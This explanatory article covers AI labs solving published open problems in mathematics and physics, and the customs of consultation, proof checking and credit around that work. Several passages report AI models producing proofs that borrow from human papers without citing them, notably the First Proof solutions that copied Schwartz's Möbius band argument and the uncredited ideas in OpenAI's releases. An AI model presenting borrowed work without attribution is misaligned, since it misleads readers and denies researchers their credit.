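# AI labs and published open problems: consulting the experts, checking the proofs and giving credit

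## Open problems, proofs and the labs that attack them

An open problem is a question, precise or loose, that nobody has answered in the published literature. Mathematics and physics have thousands of them, and researchers collect them in papers, books and websites for others to try. Since 2025 the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to solve open problems in large numbers. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count the famous problems solved each year. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all solved with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of the prime numbers. These successes have set off a dispute about what an AI company, or lab, owes to the people who posed a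 problem or were already working on it, how to be sure an AI-written proof is right, and who should get credit.

Some open problems are stated so precisely that a proof would settle them either way. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop infinite values in a finite time under the equations for the motion of fluids. Other problems are less precise. Physicists have spent a century looking for a theory that reconciles quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, but no single sentence defines in advance what would count as finding it. The person who poses a problem often also predicts the answer. The problem is then called a conjecture, and it can turn out to be false. A problem is called open when people have found no published solution, so it can stay on a list for years after someone has solved it in a paper that the keeper of the list never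 saw.

### Why researchers publish problems they cannot solve

Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that compiling a list of problems can focus a field's attention and give graduate students and postdocs something to aim at. David Hilbert was already arguing for the value of mathematical problems in 1900. In Anderson's field, algebraic combinatorics, the University of Minnesota hosted a conference on open problems in 2022, followed by a volume of proceedings. The mathematician Sam Hopkins also keeps a blog where he and others post more. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for a verified solution to each. By the start of 2026 only one had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003.

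Lists of open problems also matter to careers. The computer scientist Spielman (2026) writes in *The Big Reset in Mathematics* that solving a known problem is the easiest way for a young researcher to build a reputation, because someone who solves their own problem must first persuade others that the question was worth asking. Researchers don't have to do this when a respected mathematician has already written the problem down.

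People also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying at about the age of 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies, among other things, that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the second row rises in equal steps. The next row of differences is therefore all 6s. He worked out by experiment that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, Gowers understood them far better than he otherwise would have.

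Mathematicians disagree about how much of a problem's value lies in its answer. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They describe famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses" for measuring how well people understand a subject, and solving them as a tool and proxy for that understanding. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign, partly because he thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems. This disagreement affects what a lab gives or takes away when it publishes an answer. For a mathematician at the problem-solving end, the answer is much of the value, while for one at the other end, an answer that nobody can explain leaves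 most of the work undone and may discourage people from doing it.

### From a solution to a textbook

A researcher who believes they have a proof writes it up and usually posts it as a preprint, a manuscript made public before any journal has accepted it. The preprint lets colleagues look for mistakes and puts a date on the result, which can matter a good deal. In September 2026 Dor Minzer of MIT heard that OpenAI might be about to announce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computing problems are hard even to solve approximately. Minzer had spent seven years on related questions. Three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper of their own. They noted on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not yet in the state they would have liked.

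A journal's editor then sends the paper to referees, normally anonymous specialists, who look for errors, judge whether the result is interesting enough to publish and ask for changes. Meanwhile the authors give talks and answer questions. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine unpaid members advise AI companies, sets out the norm for authors in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). They "should understand the mathematical argument" of their paper, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for what it contains. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that mathematicians traditionally did not hurry even after writing the paper, but thought further and developed the work before explaining it to others in lectures.

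After publication, other people shorten the argument, isolate the new method and connect it with what they already know. If all goes well, the Fields medallists write, the process ends in a textbook that a graduate student or even an undergraduate can follow. AI has not ended this stage and may be speeding it up. In early October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would badly disrupt the expected behavior of prime numbers. Within weeks mathematicians were posting simpler versions, several of them found with help from AI models, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a three-page version by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto.

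Much depends on somebody wanting to do the later work. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis says he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last conference slide, hoping that someone younger would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result "killed the incentive" to do so. Spielman makes the same point about hastily posted AI solutions, because writing a clean account takes effort and most people need to expect some credit for it.

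### Customs among researchers

Anyone may attempt an open problem, and the first person to publish a solution has usually received the credit, a convention researchers call priority. Several habits soften the resulting competition.

Mathematicians describe half-finished projects at conferences, suggest approaches to one another and mention which directions look promising. In a remark quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Tao counts this openness among "centuries of traditions of open science" and worries that it will stop if a rumor is enough to prompt an AI company to start working on a problem.

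Another habit is restraint. A professor who learns that a colleague's student is working on a problem should, by custom, leave it alone: the student could lose a thesis, and the professor would gain one more paper. This is etiquette, with no penalty beyond the poor opinion of one's peers. It can survive the arrival of AI. In 2026 the mathematician Aluna Rizzoli used an OpenAI model and a computing cluster to find, in 43 hours, an object that another group had been seeking for more than two years. He wrote to them and proposed a joint paper, one of them recounts in Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*

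Citation is the firmest of these customs. An author credits whoever had an idea first, even after reaching it independently. AGMAI treats this as standard practice and applies it to a lab's model too.

Marcus Zibrowius, a professor in Düsseldorf, thinks this picture of the profession is too generous. In *Disgusted by AI?* (Zibrowius 2026), he argues that mathematicians have always prized being first to a result, and that AI companies "are playing to our rules." He says a new theorem can win someone a job, while a clear explanation of an old one earns only a compliment, and few people apply for grants to make an existing proof easier to understand. He thinks the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reflects the same emphasis on being first. The declaration, a set of guidelines that thousands of mathematicians have signed, lists among the field's values that results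 belong to specific authors who take credit for discovering them.

He is surely right about the rewards. Spielman, who wants to change them, agrees that they created a strong incentive to publish first. But that incentive is also why the courtesies were needed. They worked among people who would meet again, referee one another's papers and write references for one another's students. A company whose business does not depend on those relationships has less reason to observe the courtesies.

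### Proof assistants and internal models

A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. Formalization is the translation of a statement or proof into such a language. Most labs use Lean, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A successful check rules out gaps in the reasoning, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

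An internal model is one that a lab uses but has not released. Outsiders can use a public model, often for a fee, so anyone can repeat an experiment on it. For example, Anderson gave three problems from the combinatorics list to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The models struggled with the first but produced papers offering solutions to the other two, within a couple of hours for each. He posted the papers, unchecked, with his prompts. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat an experiment on the internal model that it began training on 28 August 2026. That model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

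### Why labs want open problems

Labs need tests that their models cannot pass from memory. A model trained on much of the internet may have seen the solution to any published exercise, so a correct answer can reflect recall as easily as reasoning. The organizers of First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, tried to avoid this by choosing ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data. AI models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A truly open problem is a better safeguard because it has no known solution to recall, although a model may still draw on published ideas that come close to one.

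Mathematics also offers an unusually clear test of a model, because a proof is either valid or it isn't, and a proof assistant can check a formal version without relying on the lab's word. Readers can disagree indefinitely about whether a model has written a good essay. On 1 August 2026, the date given in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computation that found all ten at roughly $2,000 at the company's commercial prices. It also says that OpenAI evaluates models on open research problems during development, and that one such evaluation led to its disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A model may therefore solve a problem that someone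 has worked on for years during a routine test.

Publicity is another possible motive for choosing famous problems, since newspapers report a solution to a Millennium Problem but not an equally difficult lemma. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) opened its picture caption with the claim that an unreleased model had needed just 88 hours. AGMAI has urged labs to stop treating mathematical results as "marketing vehicles", and a critic of one OpenAI paper complained to Scientific American of a "big PR machine" that cares more about sounding impressive than about accuracy. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says the work is meant to help scientists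 advance research that benefits everyone. OpenAI has stated that it uses open problems as tests, whereas critics are inferring, if reasonably, that publicity drives the choice of problems. Both motives favor the same famous questions.

### Events from October 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff announce that GPT-5 has solved open Erdős problems; the solutions were already in the literature |
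| May 2026 | OpenAI announces an AI disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture |
| 2 June 2026 | Mathematicians, computer scientists and historians of mathematics publish the Leiden Declaration |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 11 September 2026 | Twenty-five Fields medallists publish their declaration |
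| 21 September 2026 | OpenAI announces that it is working with AGMAI |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts, by the count in Huxiu |
| 26 October 2026 | OpenAI releases a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude |
| 2 December 2026 | Google DeepMind posts a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture |

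## What posting a problem in public permits

By custom, anyone may attempt an open problem, so a mathematician who publishes one cannot forbid a lab from trying it. But people publish problems for different reasons, and a lab that assumes every poster wants an answer will often be wrong.

### Four things a posting can be

Suppose a mathematician writes down a conjecture about graphs that they cannot prove. Depending on how and where they do it, the posting can be any of these:

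- Invitation: they ask readers to try the problem, by writing that a proof would be welcome or by offering money for one.
- Permission: they list the problem as open, set no conditions and leave readers free to try.
- Notice: they let readers know that somebody is already at work, for example by promising a proof in a later paper.
- Record: they write the problem down for another purpose, such as showing where a method stops working. They have human colleagues in mind and give no thought to machines.

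A lab can tell these apart by asking who posted the problem, for whom, and on what terms. Who posted it matters because people who keep lists of problems often did not pose them. Someone who copies another person's conjecture can invite attempts at it but cannot consent on that person's behalf. The intended audience may be AI companies, the whole profession or a seminar of thirty people. The terms include deadlines, prizes, the form an answer must take and any promise to tell the poser about an answer.

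One page can be several of these things at once. If its statements conflict, the more specific one should count for more. For example, a note that a student is working on problem 12 is better evidence about that problem than a general welcome at the top of the list.

### Challenges written for AI

The clearest invitations come from mathematicians who set problems for AI systems. In February 2026 eleven of them, including Spielman, published ten questions from their own research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The questions were not open in the full sense, since their authors knew the answers and kept them encrypted until 13 February. Consent was simple because the posers were largely the organizers, and they included a question only once its authors had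 agreed to release a human proof on schedule. The organizers invited anyone to try, asked for complete transcripts and set no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof questions and posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged, informed by experts, that at least five were probably correct. It had also thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. Staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that this was less clean than a controlled evaluation. First Proof was meant to test AI without human mathematical input. The organizers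 did not enforce this in the first round, but the staff's help makes the score hard to interpret because it reflects what the model and staff achieved together.

The organizers attached far more terms to the next round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that retained no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. One contributor asked to withdraw a problem after a model's literature search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Competing teams had to submit systems built on publicly available models, let the organizers run them and allow publication of all the output. These terms excluded internal models like the one OpenAI had used in February. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took part, along with three systems that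 academic teams had built on public models. Running the whole set of problems cost between $117 for ChatGPT and $4,799 for the system from the University of California, Los Angeles.

Thirty specialists then refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed no more than minor revisions. For two others, the best attempt took an approach that might work, but repairing it would take substantial human effort. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

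The organizers had told referees not to mark a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however poor its citations. This mattered for a problem set by Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had already proved a conjecture about paper Möbius bands and posed a variant of it. Two of the passing solutions borrowed heavily from his published paper, even using the same labels, without citing it. One referee called it "pretty shocking" that a bibliography listing older papers omitted his. Schwartz had invited AI systems to solve his problem and had foreseen that they might adapt his proof, but he had not waived credit for it.

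The research nonprofit Epoch AI invites attempts at unsolved mathematics problems. According to its *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems for its list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and a board of three mathematicians reviews them. At a minimum, a problem must be ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. Each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that tests proposed answers, for instance by checking that certain whole numbers satisfy an equation. The method suits questions that ask for a specific object, and Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the objects on its list do not exist or are out of reach. If a verifier accepts an AI system's answer, Epoch waits for a mathematician to confirm it before adding it to the headline count. It also informs the mathematicians who proposed the problem, so they can help explain the solution if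 they wish.

People who propose a problem to Epoch know what will happen to it, and Epoch pays mathematicians for the work. But a person can propose a problem that someone else posed. One problem on the list amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question about whether a certain kind of exotic sphere exists, and no proposer could consent on behalf of all the topologists who work on it.

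Consent also depends on knowing who is behind the invitation. OpenAI had funded Epoch's original FrontierMath, a set of problems with known answers, and had access to much of it, which caused a dispute in January 2025. Ericson and Rute (2025) discussed the dispute in *Open open benchmarks*, a thread on a forum for Lean users. One possible grievance Rute listed was that Epoch had not told its paid contributors about the funding or how OpenAI would use their problems. He thought Epoch had made "a huge mistake" but that its critics were too harsh, since it had kept some problems from OpenAI and promised to be open about funding in future. Epoch AI now discloses that, as of July 2026, only OpenAI had bought access to the verifiers for the newer list, which Epoch developed independently and owns.

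### Prizes and the Erdős problems

Anyone may try for a prize, and its terms show what the sponsor wants in return. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions and offered money for many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Since his death in 1996, a foundation has handled the payments. It pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution, according to Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who keeps the main list of Erdős's problems. A lab may try for one of these prizes, but posting a Lean file on its website would not earn it. The Clay Institute's $1 million prizes also require more than an announcement.

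Many Erdős problems carry no prize, and most people now find them on Bloom's site, erdosproblems.com. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that Bloom built the site in 2023 to keep track of the problems for himself and hardly expected others to use it. By the test above, it began as a record. It became a meeting place after he added comments in August 2025. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted progress on one problem and defended his argument to Terence Tao, who came to agree with it.

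Labs then saw that the list could serve as a test set. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, ran Gemini on 700 of the conjectures that Bloom had labeled open. According to Quanta Magazine, they solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Bloom had told readers on his site not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is unsolved, and to search the literature before investing much effort. OpenAI staff ran into the same difficulty in October 2025. So did Kevin Barreto, who announced an AI solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning but learned within hours that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

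Bloom has accepted solutions found with AI, and ChatGPT wrote much of the site's code. In December 2025, though, Bloom (2025) turned down a suggestion on the Lean forum to add "AI based enhancements" to the site. The site's users have written guidance on making an AI-generated proof more credible, for example by formalizing it. Bloom's main complaint is about people who send 100- to 200-page papers that an AI model has written and checked but no human has read. People may therefore use AI on the site's problems, on the understanding that they do some of the checking themselves. By December 2025 each problem's page also had a line where users could say they were currently working on it, which a lab will miss if it copies only the problem statements.

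In 2026 Bloom, who keeps the list, invited AI attempts on part of it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. AI models must prove or disprove each one in Lean. In the first official run, each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra reached five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records. A lab can point to an explicit request from Bloom for these 68 problems, but not for the rest of the list.

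### Papers and talks

Research papers often end with a paragraph on future work, where authors may want to show that their result leads somewhere, admit what they could not do, or claim the next step for themselves. Authors who write "We leave this to the interested reader" are permitting others to work on the problem, while those who write "we will return to this in a sequel" are giving notice that they plan to do it themselves. That difference can be lost when somebody extracts the conjecture without the sentence around it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) introduces OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures that mathematicians have made "in the wild", and evaluates language models on a random sample. This is a fairer test of AI than a few famous successes, but a conjecture can end up in such a dataset without anyone submitting it. Six of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch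 also came from papers still in preparation, but their authors had knowingly handed over the problems and already had the proofs.

An open problem mentioned in a talk has a smaller audience and usually no stated terms. In 2026 a speaker at the Simons Institute in Berkeley raised a question about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum mechanics to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor in Los Angeles, both heard the question and worked on it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan checked and redirected the model every two hours. Sahai and his colleague Prabhanjan Ananth used it through a university system that generates and criticizes possible solutions. They submitted their paper three hours and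 18 minutes before Ragavan submitted his.

A speaker who describes an open problem to a room of specialists usually hopes that one of them will take it up, and these three did. They also checked the proofs, wrote the papers and later discussed merging them. It's less clear that the speaker was inviting a company that heard about the problem second-hand to run it through an internal model. Ananth says people now generally react to an open problem by first seeing whether GPT can solve it. Anne Broadbent, who helped create the modern theory of unclonable encryption, notes that AI can most easily do the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students. Speakers who want to protect a student's project may have to say so or leave the problem out of their talk.

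### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a thesis problem that is also on a public list. Whoever keeps the list may have posted the problem years before the student began and may not know about the thesis. A lab that finds only the list has permission to work on the problem and no reason to suspect a conflict. If the student or adviser has posted a notice, the notice should outweigh the list's general permission, just as it would for a professor, who by custom leaves a student's problem alone. But a notice may attract the competition it is meant to prevent, as Tao fears rumors already do. A student therefore has reason to sign the "currently working" line on Bloom's site only if labs will treat it as a request to hold off.

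Nobody can ask a dead poser what they meant, but they may have left evidence. Erdős offered prizes for solutions, and in a passage that UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* reproduces, he hoped that his favorite problems would require new ideas, which would lead to more general results and then to new problems. He seems to have wanted his problems solved, and nothing in the passage limits who may solve them, though it suggests that he wanted more than answers. The AI disproof of his unit-distance conjecture met that wish well, because mathematicians soon used related techniques on other important problems, and four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture. OpenAI's October release may have done less to meet it so far. About a month later, Karagila (2026) reported in *Blog posts from 2026* that most people he had talked to were in no particular rush to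 read the papers. If a dead poser left no prizes or reflections, a lab has only the published problem to go on, and the only remaining interests are those of the living people who work on it.

If someone posted a problem in 1999 with the words "open to anyone", a lab qualifies on a literal reading. Mathematicians had used computers in proofs since the 1970s, so the poster could have excluded computers and didn't. But the poster would have expected a solver who spent months on the problem, learned something from it and probably wrote to say how it went. The Erdős graph theory site that Fan Chung's students began in 2010 has a similar purpose, which is to inspire "those looking for difficult problems to tackle", according to UC San Diego's *About this Website*.

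The literal reading is less convincing when the solver is a lab, because a lab can attempt hundreds of problems at once, whereas a person attempts a few in a year. In the remark that Willison quotes, Tao worries that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". The fairest reading of the 1999 posting is that it permits an AI attempt but does not request one, and that the poster would still expect the citation, readable explanation and letter that a human solver would have given them. If the poster is alive, a lab could email to ask whether they still want the problem solved, and by whom.

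## What consulting the experts can mean, from before the attempt to after the proof

Consulting the experts here means asking people who know a problem for information, advice or consent. A lab can do this at five stages: choosing the problem, working on it, checking the proof before announcing it, planning the release, and explaining the result afterwards. An expert can change much more if the lab asks whether to attempt the problem at all than if it sends them the finished proof two days before the announcement, though the lab can describe either as consultation. Some choices disappear as each stage passes. Once a model has found a proof, for instance, the lab can no longer leave the problem to a doctoral student.

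Labs also consult mathematicians about the profession as a whole. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in early August 2026 to discuss what would be left for people to do if AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. Such a meeting could influence a lab's general policy, but the mathematicians who attend cannot speak for everyone whose problem the lab might pick next.

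### Choosing the problem

An expert consulted before the attempt can influence almost everything about it. They can tell the lab that a student is halfway through a thesis on the problem, that an old paper already contains the answer, or that a slightly different question would be more useful. They can also share partial results and agree with the lab on who will be an author. But there is no proof for them to check yet, and if the model makes no progress, much of their advice will have been wasted.

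OpenAI involved experts this early for a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision from a complex number called an amplitude. They had often presumed that a gluon amplitude was always zero when, roughly, a single gluon spins the opposite way from all the others. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study thought otherwise. Guevara had worked out an expression for these amplitudes, but it was extremely complicated and the three physicists could not simplify it. They had tried ChatGPT, which Strominger says "just fumbled."

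According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the invitation came from Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI that autumn to work on its science program. Strominger chose a problem that a serious collaborative effort had failed to solve but that he could state clearly to a model. Neither man expected the model to succeed, but Lupsasca thought the physicists' feedback would help OpenAI improve it. Instead, GPT-5.2 Pro, a public model, proposed a formula, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The four physicists then spent a week analysing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, with Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, as a fifth author. They posted it on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

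The physicists brought the problem to OpenAI, so OpenAI did not have to guess whether they wanted it solved, and the people who had done the earlier work became coauthors of the answer. The arrangement worked less well as a check on the result. eWeek reports that Harvard and Cambridge researchers verified the formula, but these were probably Strominger and Skinner, who had believed from the start that the amplitudes were not zero.

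It also depended on a personal connection. OpenAI now has a web page where any scientist or mathematician can propose a collaboration, including on a single problem. The page helps people who want to bring a problem to the company, but not someone whose problem OpenAI has already chosen from a list.

### Working on it

An expert who joins while the model is working may be too late to question the choice of problem, because the project already has momentum. But they can steer the model away from approaches that specialists know will fail, and notice when an intermediate result is worth publishing on its own. They may also understand the proof as it develops, which is easier than starting with a finished manuscript.

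One example is Google DeepMind's work with the mathematician Carlo Pagano, which concerns a failure of unique factorization. Every whole number greater than 1 breaks into primes in only one way, but this can fail in a quadratic field, a number system made by adding the square root of a whole number to the ordinary fractions. With the square root of −5 available, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. A field's class group measures how badly unique factorization fails there. Its 5-torsion subgroup consists of the elements for which combining five copies gives the group's neutral element.

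In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of such subgroups across all imaginary quadratic fields, those made with the square root of a negative number. They said the average should be exactly 2 for 3-torsion, 5-torsion and the torsion for every other odd prime. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had even shown that the average stays below some fixed limit, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). On 2 December 2026 DeepMind posted a 191-page proof that the average for 5 is exactly 2, along with a 70-page companion paper that proves, among other things, that 3 divides the size of the class group for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

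Two systems of AI agents, Cogentic and Aletheia 2, did the mathematics, running on an internal version of Gemini 4. 凤凰网 names Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University in Canada, as the only human collaborator. DeepMind attributes both the initial discovery and the later advances to Cogentic working under Pagano's guidance, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). "Guidance" could mean anything from supplying the central strategy to telling the system to keep going. Cogentic can produce research without a specialist. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a week earlier Google had posted six papers that Cogentic wrote with no human involvement after the initial prompt. So DeepMind may not have needed the number theorist it chose to work with on Cohen–Lenstra.

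Pagano was also a visiting researcher at DeepMind, which gave him access to an unreleased model, but he was more a member of the team than an outside adviser. One number theorist also cannot speak for the others who study class groups, and his involvement did not settle how outsiders would check the result. According to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), DeepMind said the main theorems had passed a check in Lean and that it would publish the code soon, but the code was still not available on 5 December.

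### Checking the proof before the announcement

Once there is a proof, experts can look for errors, say whether the result is new and point out earlier work that it should cite. Mistakes about any of these are much easier to fix before an announcement than after. For example, a specialist could have prevented OpenAI's mistaken Erdős announcement of October 2025.

OpenAI took more care in May 2026 with the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates it with nine dots. A row of them an inch apart gives eight pairs at that distance, while a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős showed that a much finer grid, with carefully chosen spacing, does slightly better for large numbers of dots, and he conjectured that no arrangement could improve on this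 in any important way. On 16 April 2026 Bloom included it in a blog post of ten top problems. He wanted to correct the impression that Erdős's questions were all easy ones that nobody had tried, writes vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*

About three weeks later, OpenAI staff asked an internal model whether Erdős was right. The model found a better arrangement by constructing a highly symmetrical lattice in a higher-dimensional space and projecting it onto the plane. OpenAI then privately asked several mathematicians, including Gowers, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Will Sawin, to verify the proof. They had at most two weeks before OpenAI announced the result on 20 May.

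The mathematicians confirmed that the proof was correct. Sawin also improved on the model's construction, others cleaned up the argument, and the group wrote a companion paper about the proof's significance without OpenAI's direct involvement. Tech Jack Solutions counts nine authors, including Bloom, who had documented the errors in OpenAI's claims of October 2025. Because OpenAI asked one of its best-informed critics, the group's approval is more convincing than if the company had picked only admirers.

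Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who also wrote a commentary for OpenAI, said the experts recognized ideas in the proof that were very similar to ones in earlier papers, which the model had not credited. It was harder for them to work out where the model's ideas came from, because OpenAI showed them only an edited version of the model's reasoning. A reader of the proof alone cannot tell whether a model rediscovered an idea or took it from a paper in its training data.

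Wood also thinks that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they spent understanding the model's, they would have found one. She may be right, because the necessary tools already existed and most specialists had been trying to prove the conjecture. If OpenAI had consulted them before it ran the model, they might have chosen to search for a counterexample themselves, but it contacted them only after the model had found one.

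### Planning the release

Besides setting the release date, the lab has to decide which files to publish, who sees them first, how the paper explains the main idea, and what the announcement says about earlier work. An expert can improve all of these decisions if given enough time.

Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, spent a couple of years as a graduate student on parallel repetition, a question about games for two players who cannot communicate. A referee sends each player a question and checks whether their answers fit together. If even the best strategy sometimes loses, the players' chance of winning every copy ought to shrink quickly when they must play many copies of the game at once. Ran Raz proved that for ordinary players it shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. In the quantum version, the players may share entangled particles, which lets them coordinate in ways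 that ordinary players cannot. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance still shrinks, but his proof guaranteed only a much slower, polynomial rate.

Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, says the exponential version remained one of his favorite problems and that he always meant to return to it. He had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month earlier, without much progress. Then Lijie Chen sent him and a couple of others a write-up of OpenAI's proof. Yuen was busy and had not read it when OpenAI published the result on 1 August as one of ten results.

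Yuen is in awe of OpenAI's result, is pleased that the proof starts where his own paper stopped, and apologizes to Chen for not having looked sooner. He doesn't complain that OpenAI should have asked him first, but he does criticize the writing. OpenAI's paper explains routine definitions at length, then introduces its crucial step in Section 4 as if it were obvious. He says that if a person had written the paper, this would make him suspect that they were hiding something. He thinks OpenAI could have improved it with a couple more prompts. If OpenAI had given him a few weeks and told him when it planned to publish, he could have said which step to put first.

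A lab that gives short notice to a few readers can also miss people whose work the proof uses. After the August release, two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in the proofs, according to *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026).

OpenAI tried something more ambitious for three results that it announced on 26 October. It asked outside experts to act as what it called shepherds, each organizing a group to understand one of them. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company says the shepherds advised three different ways of releasing the work:

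- Local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture: the model had proved a 1991 conjecture of Christopher Sogge, which says roughly that waves cannot stay tightly focused for long. The proof also settles how thin a shape can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. OpenAI published the model's raw output and the Lean proof for everyone at once.
- The Exponential Time Hypothesis: the model had disproved a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI gave the material to a named group of experts and published it at the same time.
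- Quantum field theory: the model had proved that theories including quantum chromodynamics, which describes the force between quarks, are mathematically well defined. A group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross kept the model's output private so that its members could write the result up themselves.

The details of the first two arrangements come from *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that a language model wrote, so they deserve some caution. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) independently reports that the manuscript on the Exponential Time Hypothesis is public and that OpenAI has released a formalization. The physics arrangement also appears in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026).

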